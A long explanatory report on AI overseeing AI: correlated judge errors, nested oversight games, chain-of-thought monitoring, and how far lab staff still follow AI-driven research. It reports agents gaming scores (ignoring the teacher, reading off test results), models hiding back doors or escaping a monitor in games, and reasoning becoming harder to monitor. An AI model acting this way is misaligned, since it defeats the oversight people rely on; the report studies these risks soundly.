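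Critics have called a system in which AI reviews AI-written papers "locally rational" but empty, because each author and reviewer saves time while the field learns less. This may be too pessimistic about papers whose results a machine can verify, such as computer-checked proofs. For other papers the worry is reasonable, because reviewing is one of the few times a researcher has to read a stranger's work closely enough to criticise it.

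The preprint server arXiv has responded by limiting how many papers each person can submit. Dougherty and Kiesler would instead let software verify what it can and leave a human expert to judge whether the work matters. They would also credit reviewers for their work and reward personal comments, including reviewers' doubts about their own judgement. An AI could imitate such comments, so editors would still need a way to tell whether the reviewer had read the paper.

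## Can AI systems oversee other AI systems?

The maintainers, moderators and editors described so far could have judged most of the material themselves with enough time. Scalable oversight deals with a harder case, where people could not reliably judge an AI system's work even with unlimited time.

The usual proposal is to let AI help with supervision. People start with an assistant whose work they can check and use it to help them supervise a somewhat stronger system. Once they trust that system, they use it to help supervise an even stronger one. People stay in charge throughout, but each repetition adds a layer between them and the newest system's work.

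### Early proposals

In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people rate work that is too difficult to rate alone. The ratings train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate a piece of work, and its scores then train another AI system. The assistants are trained in the same way on easier tasks. Someone rating the design of a power station might have one assistant check the calculations and another compare the design with the safety rules. The method assumes that people can break a difficult judgement into easier ones without losing anything important.

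Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in the same year, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who may know far less than they do. The judge only has to decide which side argued better, and the proposal rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) points out that the debaters might work together to deceive the judge. One position might also be easier to argue for, whether or not it is true.

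Weak-to-strong supervision, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets researchers study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves before the need arises. A weak model stands in for the human supervisors by labelling examples, sometimes wrongly, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. In the worst case, the stronger model just learns to repeat the weak model's mistakes. But it may already have learned enough to pick up the intended task from the flawed labels, and so outperform the weak model.

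*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods like these in production. A simpler arrangement, in which one AI agent monitors another's actions and reasoning, is common, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a summary of tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

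### What a second checker adds

All these methods rely on one system catching what another gets wrong. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of faults, and a second reviewer, working separately, also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they tend to miss the same faults, more get past both:

share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of faults that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both reviewers always miss the same faults. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

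| Correlation | Of 1,000 faults, both miss | Of the first reviewer's 100 misses, the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still catches almost half of the faults the first one missed, so it may well be worth having. But an organisation that assumes the two reviewers' misses are independent will believe that 10 faults got through when the true number is 55. The formula leaves out the false positives that a second reviewer adds.

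Larger panels have the same problem. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much statistical information as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size provides less information than two independent judges.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Language models make the same mistakes as each other much more often than chance would suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing would have given 33%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they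 came from different companies and had different designs.

A model's own mistakes affect how well it can grade another model. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Underrating stronger models is a particular problem for scalable oversight, where the overseer is usually weaker than the system it grades.

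In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the same 400 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

By the formula for panels, those three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge. Three independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 98%. On a second set of 300 pairs, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average single judge.

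Choosing leading models from different companies didn't help much, because they were about as correlated with each other as three models from Google. Smaller open-weight models made quite different mistakes from the leading ones, so adding them to the panel roughly doubled the independent information. But on the 400 pairs, the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok, probably because the added judges were wrong much more often.

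Shared errors can also mislead people who use AI judges to compare AI systems. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another under a test that treated every vote as independent, but not under a test that allowed for shared errors.

Some of these errors may come from the human labels. If a label is wrong or debatable, accurate judges will all seem to make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge. It lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause, along with similar training and overly literal readings of the instructions. None of these studies measured how often two models miss the same bug, so 0.56 is only a rough guide to code review.

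A model may also favour its own work. This matters because companies often use the same model to do work and to review it, as Anthropic does when Claude reviews code that Claude wrote. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding the models' names made little difference. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as they favoured their own.

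*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that most of the self-preference reported in earlier studies reflected uncertainty rather than favouritism. A model that finds a question hard is likely to answer it badly and to judge other answers to it badly too. The researchers repeated four well-known studies and compared each judge's verdicts on its own answers with verdicts that did not involve those answers. Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

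In both cases, a judge that approves its own wrong answer lets the error through. Switching to another equally capable model should fix favouritism, but it is less likely to help when the question is hard, because a question that is hard for one leading model is probably hard for the others.

### How many layers are best?

Stacking reviewers on the same piece of work is different from a chain in which each system supervises a slightly stronger one. Engels and colleagues call such a chain nested scalable oversight and estimated how often it would succeed. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it:

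- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument between two models and decides which of them is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a back door in a program that must still pass its tests, and the overseer inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. Another model narrates the events and decides who won.

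They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. Each model also has a rating for general ability, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's skill at a game rises linearly with its general ability, between a floor below which it is too weak to play and a ceiling above which it stops improving.

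They then split the gap between the trusted overseer and the strongest opponent into n equal steps. At each step, the overseer faces an opponent only slightly stronger than itself. If the overseer wins, that opponent becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the probabilities of winning each one. Adding steps makes each contest easier but creates more contests that could be lost. They calculated the product for each n from 1 to 20 and took the highest.

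As a simplified example, suppose the overseer and its opponent differ by 400 points in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game for both. The table compares two games. In the first, equally capable models are evenly matched. In the second, the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage.

| Steps | Success in an even game | Success in a game that favours the overseer |
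|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

In the even game, every added step makes success less likely. In the game that favours the overseer, two steps are best, but going from one step to two helps much less than playing a more favourable game.

With the models they tested, and with the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates at a general gap of 400 points:

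| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The effects of greater ability are somewhat encouraging. In Debate, greater ability helped judges but did not help debaters win. In Backdoor Code, it mostly helped the opponents, because they more often produced a back door that worked, not because their back doors were harder to spot.

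These percentages are a poor guide to today's systems. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and they acted as adversaries only because they were told to. Engels and colleagues also tested single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that the steps are independent. In a real chain, one failure could make the next more likely. Their advice to choose a method that favours the overseer before adding layers depends less on the exact figures.

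They also note that the risk builds up if people have to repeat the process and any failure would be permanent. A chain that succeeded 99% of the time would have less than a 50% chance of getting through 69 repetitions without a failure.

### Claude works on the problem

If AI could improve the methods of oversight, people might keep up with stronger systems for longer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have Claude improve methods for weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak teacher trains a stronger model. The experiment measured how much each method closed the gap between the teacher's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, closing 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and closing 97% would mean 79.4%.

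Two researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, with a shared forum for their findings and a server that scored each idea, and recovered 97%. The comparison was not equal, because the agents worked 800 hours in total, far more than two people could work in a week. But those hours cost only about $18,000, or $22 each.

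The best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics tasks that the agents had not seen, and 47% on coding tasks. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding performance worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic thinks this may be because the scoring was simple and it tried only one idea, but it also found that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they had.

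Some agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics tasks, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another was supposed to have a model predict whether code was correct, but it ran the code against tests and read off the answer instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

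They could do so partly because they had chosen a problem with a clear score. Anthropic acknowledges that people picked the problem and designed the scoring. The score also depended on knowing the correct answers. Nobody would have those answers in the situation that weak-to-strong supervision is meant to represent, so it could be hard to tell whether a method worked or only seemed to.

Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in this kind of research could move from having ideas to evaluating them. It has since had Claude train models to reduce common failures such as deception and flattery, again using benchmarks to measure success. If the benchmarks are flawed, agents that are good at raising scores will probably find the flaws.

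### When each agent leaves it to another

Teams of AI agents can also overlook problems that one agent working alone would have dealt with. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single Claude agent and to a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending.

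With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about five or less with the two least capable models. But greater capability did not always widen the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

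Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency for each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents that were each assigned one part of the program were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the fault if they did notice. After the researchers accounted for these differences statistically, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 percentage points to 4.

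Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for all the agents. The specification alone did not lead agents to test more, so it probably worked by making them more cautious.

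All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded what each agent had tested or ignored. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the results of the news task less well. Still, these findings suggest that an organisation with four AI reviewers might gain more by making one of them responsible for the result than by adding a fifth.

### Reading a model's reasoning

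Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor, which is usually another AI model, can read this *chain of thought* for signs that an agent is about to do something harmful. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the reasoning did better than those that saw only the agent's actions. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that this advantage might be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it.

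The outlook for monitoring models through their written reasoning worsened during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' poor control over that reasoning as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* expected models to become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. Better base models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some kinds of training make models better at controlling what they write.

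Based on the UK institute's tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at leaving out particular content when told to. The institute did not measure how often models leave out content without being told to.

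The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method that rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's output. The method improved monitoring in three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and brought some benefits in models without that problem. It is still unclear whether it would work as well on the most capable models.

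### Where can the chain end?

Every AI checker also needs to be checked, so at some point people need a reason to trust the result without relying on another AI system's opinion.

An accountable person could do the last check by examining only a sample. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. A company could do this by having experts thoroughly check some of the items that every AI reviewer approved, because any mistakes the reviewers all missed would be among them. This works only if the experts can judge the sample without relying on the same AI systems, so it fails for work that no expert can judge.

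A test can be the last check if it measures what people care about. It is easy to run thousands of times, but an agent may find a way to pass it without doing the job, as Claude did on the mathematics and coding tasks. Anthropic therefore wants tests that agents cannot tamper with, and it wants people to inspect the agents' methods. Tests are also more useful if outsiders can repeat them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems for automated research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

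Mathematics offers a stronger check. A proof assistant such as Lean requires proofs to be written in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from fixed logical rules. A proof with an invalid step fails, whether it came from a mathematician or an unreliable AI system. People have to trust the kernel, but it is small enough for experts to inspect. Ding and colleagues contrast this with systems that rely on a model's own judgement of whether a result is correct.

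This kind of checking can handle very long proofs. For example, mathematicians have long wanted to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", producing infinite speeds from a smooth start. If thousands of AI agents produced a formal proof that they can, people could rely on the kernel to check it instead of reading every step themselves.

People would still have to understand what the proof proves. One proof might show blowup only when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, while another might show it with no outside force. A proof checker could confirm both, but someone would have to read the formal statements and know what the presence or absence of a force means to determine which proof answers the question they had in mind.

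They also have to read the definitions behind the statement. If somebody defined "smooth" or "solution" wrongly, the kernel would correctly approve a proof of a different theorem. Checking the definitions takes a mathematician's time, but a proof ten times longer doesn't make the statement any harder to read. In Naito's terms, the review time for each item no longer has to grow with the amount of AI work behind it.

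A mathematician who reads only a theorem's statement may not know why it is true. The statement is enough for someone who wants to use the result, but not for someone who wants to adapt the proof's method to another equation.

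## How much of their own research do AI laboratories still follow?

AI developers have an unusual reason to understand the work that AI does for them, because some of it shapes the systems that will later do the checking. A flaw that a reviewer misses at an AI laboratory can pass into the next model, rather than staying in one piece of software until somebody fixes it, as it would at curl.

Suppose an agent writes the program that grades a new model's answers during training, and the program accepts code that hides an error instead of fixing it. The new model learns to hide errors. When the laboratory then uses that model to review code, the model approves other code that hides errors, perhaps including the grading program for its successor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that removing such a flaw from a finished model requires retraining it,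 and that people may never detect the flaw. Anthropic warns that the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors.

Improvements carry over too, and a better model might find its predecessor's mistakes. But in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewers had invited 182 people, so those who accepted may have been more concerned than most.

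### What the delegation figures count

As of August 2026, Claude "leads" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic released the figure in September with its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

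| AI's role | What people do | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | Nothing | None |
| Leads | Set the task, supervise, correct and approve | About 26% |
| Collaborates | Share the work with AI | Roughly 65% |
| Assists or has no role | Most or all of it | Under 10% |

A person can approve a result without understanding it, so this table would not show how much people follow even if it were precise. It is also not very precise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how each kind of task gets done, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The rise since February is probably too steep to be a grading error, but the 26% figure could be fairly inaccurate.

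OpenAI measures its agents' work in time instead. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the figure as days of "research output", but the figure measures only how long agents run, whether or not they make progress.

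The ratio does limit how closely people can watch. A researcher who spent all day watching agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour an agent ran. The agent may spend some of that hour waiting for programs to finish, which nobody needs to watch, but researchers also have other things to do. Some researchers have far more to follow than others. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

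People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents write is planning. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Every, a technology publication, describes an OpenAI agent that investigated an infrastructure problem overnight and had a researcher's data ready by morning, without needing the on-call engineer. The agent logged what it tried as it went, so someone could have retraced the repair afterwards, but the research could continue even if nobody did.

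A test at Anthropic suggests that people were still adding something by choosing the direction of research, at least in early 2026. Claude Mythos Preview proposed a better next step in 64% of 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged which next step was better.

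### Fifty transcripts a week

AI systems do most of the monitoring, too. One monitor at Anthropic checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people, according to IT之家.

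Escalating 50 cases out of 100,000, or 0.05%, may be enough if the system reliably ranks the worst cases highest. People would have to read a random sample of the other 99,950 to find out whether it does. This kind of monitor looks for dangerous actions, so even a perfect one might well ignore an agent that ran a harmless experiment and drew the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI's monitoring depends heavily on reading models' chains of thought, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to do so is steadily declining. Besides the trends that the British institute also found, he points to how people now use agents. OpenAI tries not to supervise the chain of thought during training, so that models have no incentive to hide bad intentions there. But an agent's reasoning increasingly mixes with its messages to people, other agents and tools, and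 OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.

This matters because there is no good theory of how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, so developers have to observe it. Pachocki finds weaknesses in both of the main ways to train models to behave well:

- Developers can reward actions that fit a written set of principles, usually with an AI doing the grading. The good behaviour may not extend to situations that the training did not cover.
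- They can have the model learn from examples of good conduct. If they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend those principles to reach the goal.

Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. Kahn notes a tension, since Pachocki also thinks that defending against dangerous AI will require more powerful AI. Pachocki answers that the need for defence must not excuse recklessness. His warning carries weight because he can see OpenAI's internal results and is arguing against the company's interest in moving fast. But the essay gives no figures for how far monitoring has declined.

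### Testimony from inside

Some researchers say they are already losing track of their own research. Daniel Selsam has worked at OpenAI for almost five years and was an early developer of the Lean proof assistant. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), he writes that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive. He says they increasingly depend on models even to perceive what is going on, and that he barely looks at raw code any more.

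He also fears that models may be close to systematically biasing the advice they give about alignment. A researcher's decision based on that advice could then introduce a fault into the next model, even if every line of code were correct. He does not think AI has taken over research generally. Coding is much faster, but people still have to design and interpret ambiguous experiments and decide what to scale.

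Bodkin and colleagues quote Selsam and another OpenAI researcher, known as roon. In a post, roon writes that people have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the Astra model to read what the first produced. Roon thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago.

Anthropic published a similar remark that an unnamed employee made in an internal discussion. The employee feels that nothing they do matters on days when everything works, but when everything breaks, they don't understand why and realise, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bainbridge's plant operators also discovered what they no longer knew only when they had to take over.

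Another employee misses the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run. Each one created "a little mutual awareness", but Claude now does them faster. Something similar may be happening at OpenAI, where attendance at several teams' office hours has declined and one team has stopped holding them. This does relieve a bottleneck, as OpenAI reports, but these conversations, like code review, probably also helped people learn how the rest of the system worked.

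Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described this direction as progress in *Steps of AI Adoption*, posted in July 2026. He placed Anthropic on step 3 and "pushing toward 4". In Bodkin and colleagues' summary, people on step 3 manage automated development by exception, with automatic reviews and limits on what agents receive as input. On step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them itself, and people steer by stating what they want. Neither step includes a check that anyone understands the result.

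Cherny seems to describe more automation than Anthropic's own index shows, since AI led only about a quarter of the work on that index in August. He was probably describing software development, the most automated part of the work. He also makes the product that companies would use to move through these steps.

These statements are good evidence that some capable insiders have noticed the problem in their own work, but they don't show how common it is. Selsam was writing to warn people, and Anthropic chose which remarks to publish. Someone who rarely reads code may also still understand the experiments it runs.

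### Measuring oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that could replace some of this testimony with data. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more to review, or narrow it by giving researchers more time to review.

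Eight of the metrics mostly track how capable and well-behaved AI is, how much researchers say it helps them, and how laboratories divide their staff, money and computing power. The other six relate more directly to whether people follow the work.

| Metric | What it records | What it would reveal about understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of oversight systems | The share of staged sabotage that the laboratory catches | Whether people can spot a fault, if the results separate their catches from those of AI monitors |
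| Reviews of past defects | Faults in AI-generated work, the review it had, and when the faults came to light | Whether human review still removes faults |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI output and on other activities | Whether people had time to understand the work, not whether they did |
| AI in major decisions | How far AI shaped decisions such as starting a large training run | How much people rely on AI analysis when the stakes are high |
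| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage or manipulate research | Little directly, though more incidents mean that people need to understand more |
| Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval | Where work can proceed before anyone understands it |

To test an oversight system, a laboratory would build a safe copy of its research environment and tell a model to sabotage experiments, insert back doors or manipulate results. The score would be the percentage of attempts caught. If AI monitors caught 95 of 100 attempts and human reviewers would have caught 20, the laboratory could report an excellent score even though its staff had little idea what the agents were doing.

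Reviews of past defects measure the gap most directly. Suppose AI reviews 1,000 AI-written changes at a laboratory, and people also review a random half of them. If serious faults later turn up in 20 of the changes that only AI reviewed and 10 of the others, human review is removing about half the faults that AI misses. If both figures are 10 the next year, human review is no longer adding anything. People may have stopped reading properly, or the remaining faults may be too subtle for anyone to find.

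The random choice matters because people would otherwise tend to review the riskiest changes, making the results look worse than they are. Chan and colleagues also caution that defects may surface late or not at all, and that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors.

Giving an evaluator access to such data does not guarantee that other outsiders can see it. The independent evaluator METR investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

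### Better work or lost understanding?

Laboratories could reasonably reply that if engineers at Anthropic now correct Claude less often, the obvious explanation is that it makes fewer mistakes. Nobody would want the engineers to interrupt good work just to show that they are paying attention.

AI may also make research easier to follow. Agents leave extensive logs, which people seldom do, and a laboratory can monitor an agent continuously, which no employee would accept. Chan and colleagues list both advantages. A researcher with good AI summaries might keep up with ten projects instead of two. Research directors have always worked this way, relying on reports of experiments they did not run.

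But a director who doubts a report can usually ask the person who did the work. If an agent did the work and another agent wrote the summary, there may be no person to ask. The director can ask the agent, but then has to judge its answer as well.

Following the work matters less when anyone can see the result. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and people can confirm a drop like that without reading the fixes. People need to follow an experiment more closely when its results are open to interpretation, because a wrong conclusion may look as convincing as a right one.

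Fewer corrections would fit either better work or lost understanding, but other data could distinguish the two.

| Data | If AI's work improved and people still follow it | If people have lost track |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections to ordinary work | Fall | Fall |
| Corrections to deliberately planted faults | Hold steady | Fall |
| Explanations of the work without AI help | Stay accurate | Get worse |
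| Time to diagnose a failure without AI help | Holds steady | Rises |

Claude's work could improve while its supervisors understand less of it. Defects might then fall for years even as the explanations got worse, so defect counts alone would be falsely reassuring.

Laboratories need to test AI summaries separately. A laboratory could give some researchers only the AI summary of an experiment and others the full record, then ask both groups the same questions, including some about problems the summary left out. If the summary group did as well in half the time, the summaries would be helping people follow more of the research.

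Bodkin and colleagues found that none of the measurements Anthropic and OpenAI have published addresses what staff understand. Some measurements of understanding would be quick to collect. Asking a researcher to explain last month's experiment, for example, takes about an hour. Planting faults to see whether staff notice them is harder. Planting them in live research risks leaving a fault behind in a model, while a safe copy of the environment is less realistic. People who know they are being tested will also probably read more carefully than usual.

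## Does delegating the work weaken the people who must check it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does, or in their words that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their August 2026 paper makes four claims:

1. An agent's constant requests for permission lead to approval fatigue.
2. The user loses track of the agent's plan, what it has done and why it changed course, and so cannot judge its next step.
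3. People who no longer do the work themselves get worse at it, and beginners never learn it.
4. Developers treat approvals as a sign of success and use them to train the next system. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the system learns to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and so becomes harder to oversee.

The first two are losses of attention, which can happen within hours. Losing a skill takes longer, and probably results from no longer doing the work rather than from overseeing it. Someone who supervises agents in the morning and writes code in the afternoon might keep the skill.

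The claim about training has the least evidence. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential feedback loop and do not measure it. They point out that it can arise without bad intentions whenever approval is a poor guide to whether the work was correct and properly checked. A model might also learn which failures people are unlikely to look for. Developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which Mitchell and colleagues see as a reason not to count on human feedback to correct the models. However, it also means that careless human approvals do less damage.

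### Checking the wrong things

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on attention, from observing 36 people as they supervised a coding agent. Each participant did two rounds of three short Python tasks. The agent wrote the code, and before submitting it, the participant could read it, edit it, run it on other examples or question the agent.

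Each round had three tasks. The agent's code was correct in one, failed the automatic checks because of an obvious fault in another, and passed them despite a silent fault in the third. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

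Most of them had made some effort to check:

| What participants did | Tasks with a silent fault (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two faults without this kind of targeted check.

In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent in general terms to check its work would have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. The biggest drop in the table is from participants who checked something to those who checked something relevant. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the fault but misread it.

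Counts of tests or comments would have made most of these participants look diligent. Time spent was a somewhat better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. In the second round, participants fixed 51% of the silent faults, up from 28%. They recognised the fault more often, although they did not check more often, and their confidence barely changed. Fatigue would be expected to lower the share of faults fixed, but six tasks are far fewer than a day's worth of approvals. The study can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of practice.

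Alertness may fade quickly once the agent seems to be working again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. This evidence is weak because the second group had only six people and some faults were much harder to find than others.

Dissanayake and colleagues did not compare these participants with people who wrote the code themselves or reviewed a colleague's. So the study shows that people can oversee an agent badly without realising it, but not that working with the agent made them worse at it. People who often used AI agents were no worse at fixing the faults than people who rarely did. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

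Participants might also take more care at work. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, several said they deliberately skipped checks when the result did not matter much, which is often sensible. But some had noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention.

Reviewers can also become less thorough without any AI. Frakes and Wasserman found this among US patent examiners when promotions left them less time for each application. The examiners probably had not lost skill, because they were gaining experience. If an organisation's reviewers start approving more, it should check whether they have enough time before concluding that AI has weakened their judgement.

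### Learning a new tool with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment on whether people learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and retrieving records while handling any that were missing.

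Half of them had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write a complete, correct solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the library's concepts and could read and find faults in code that used it.

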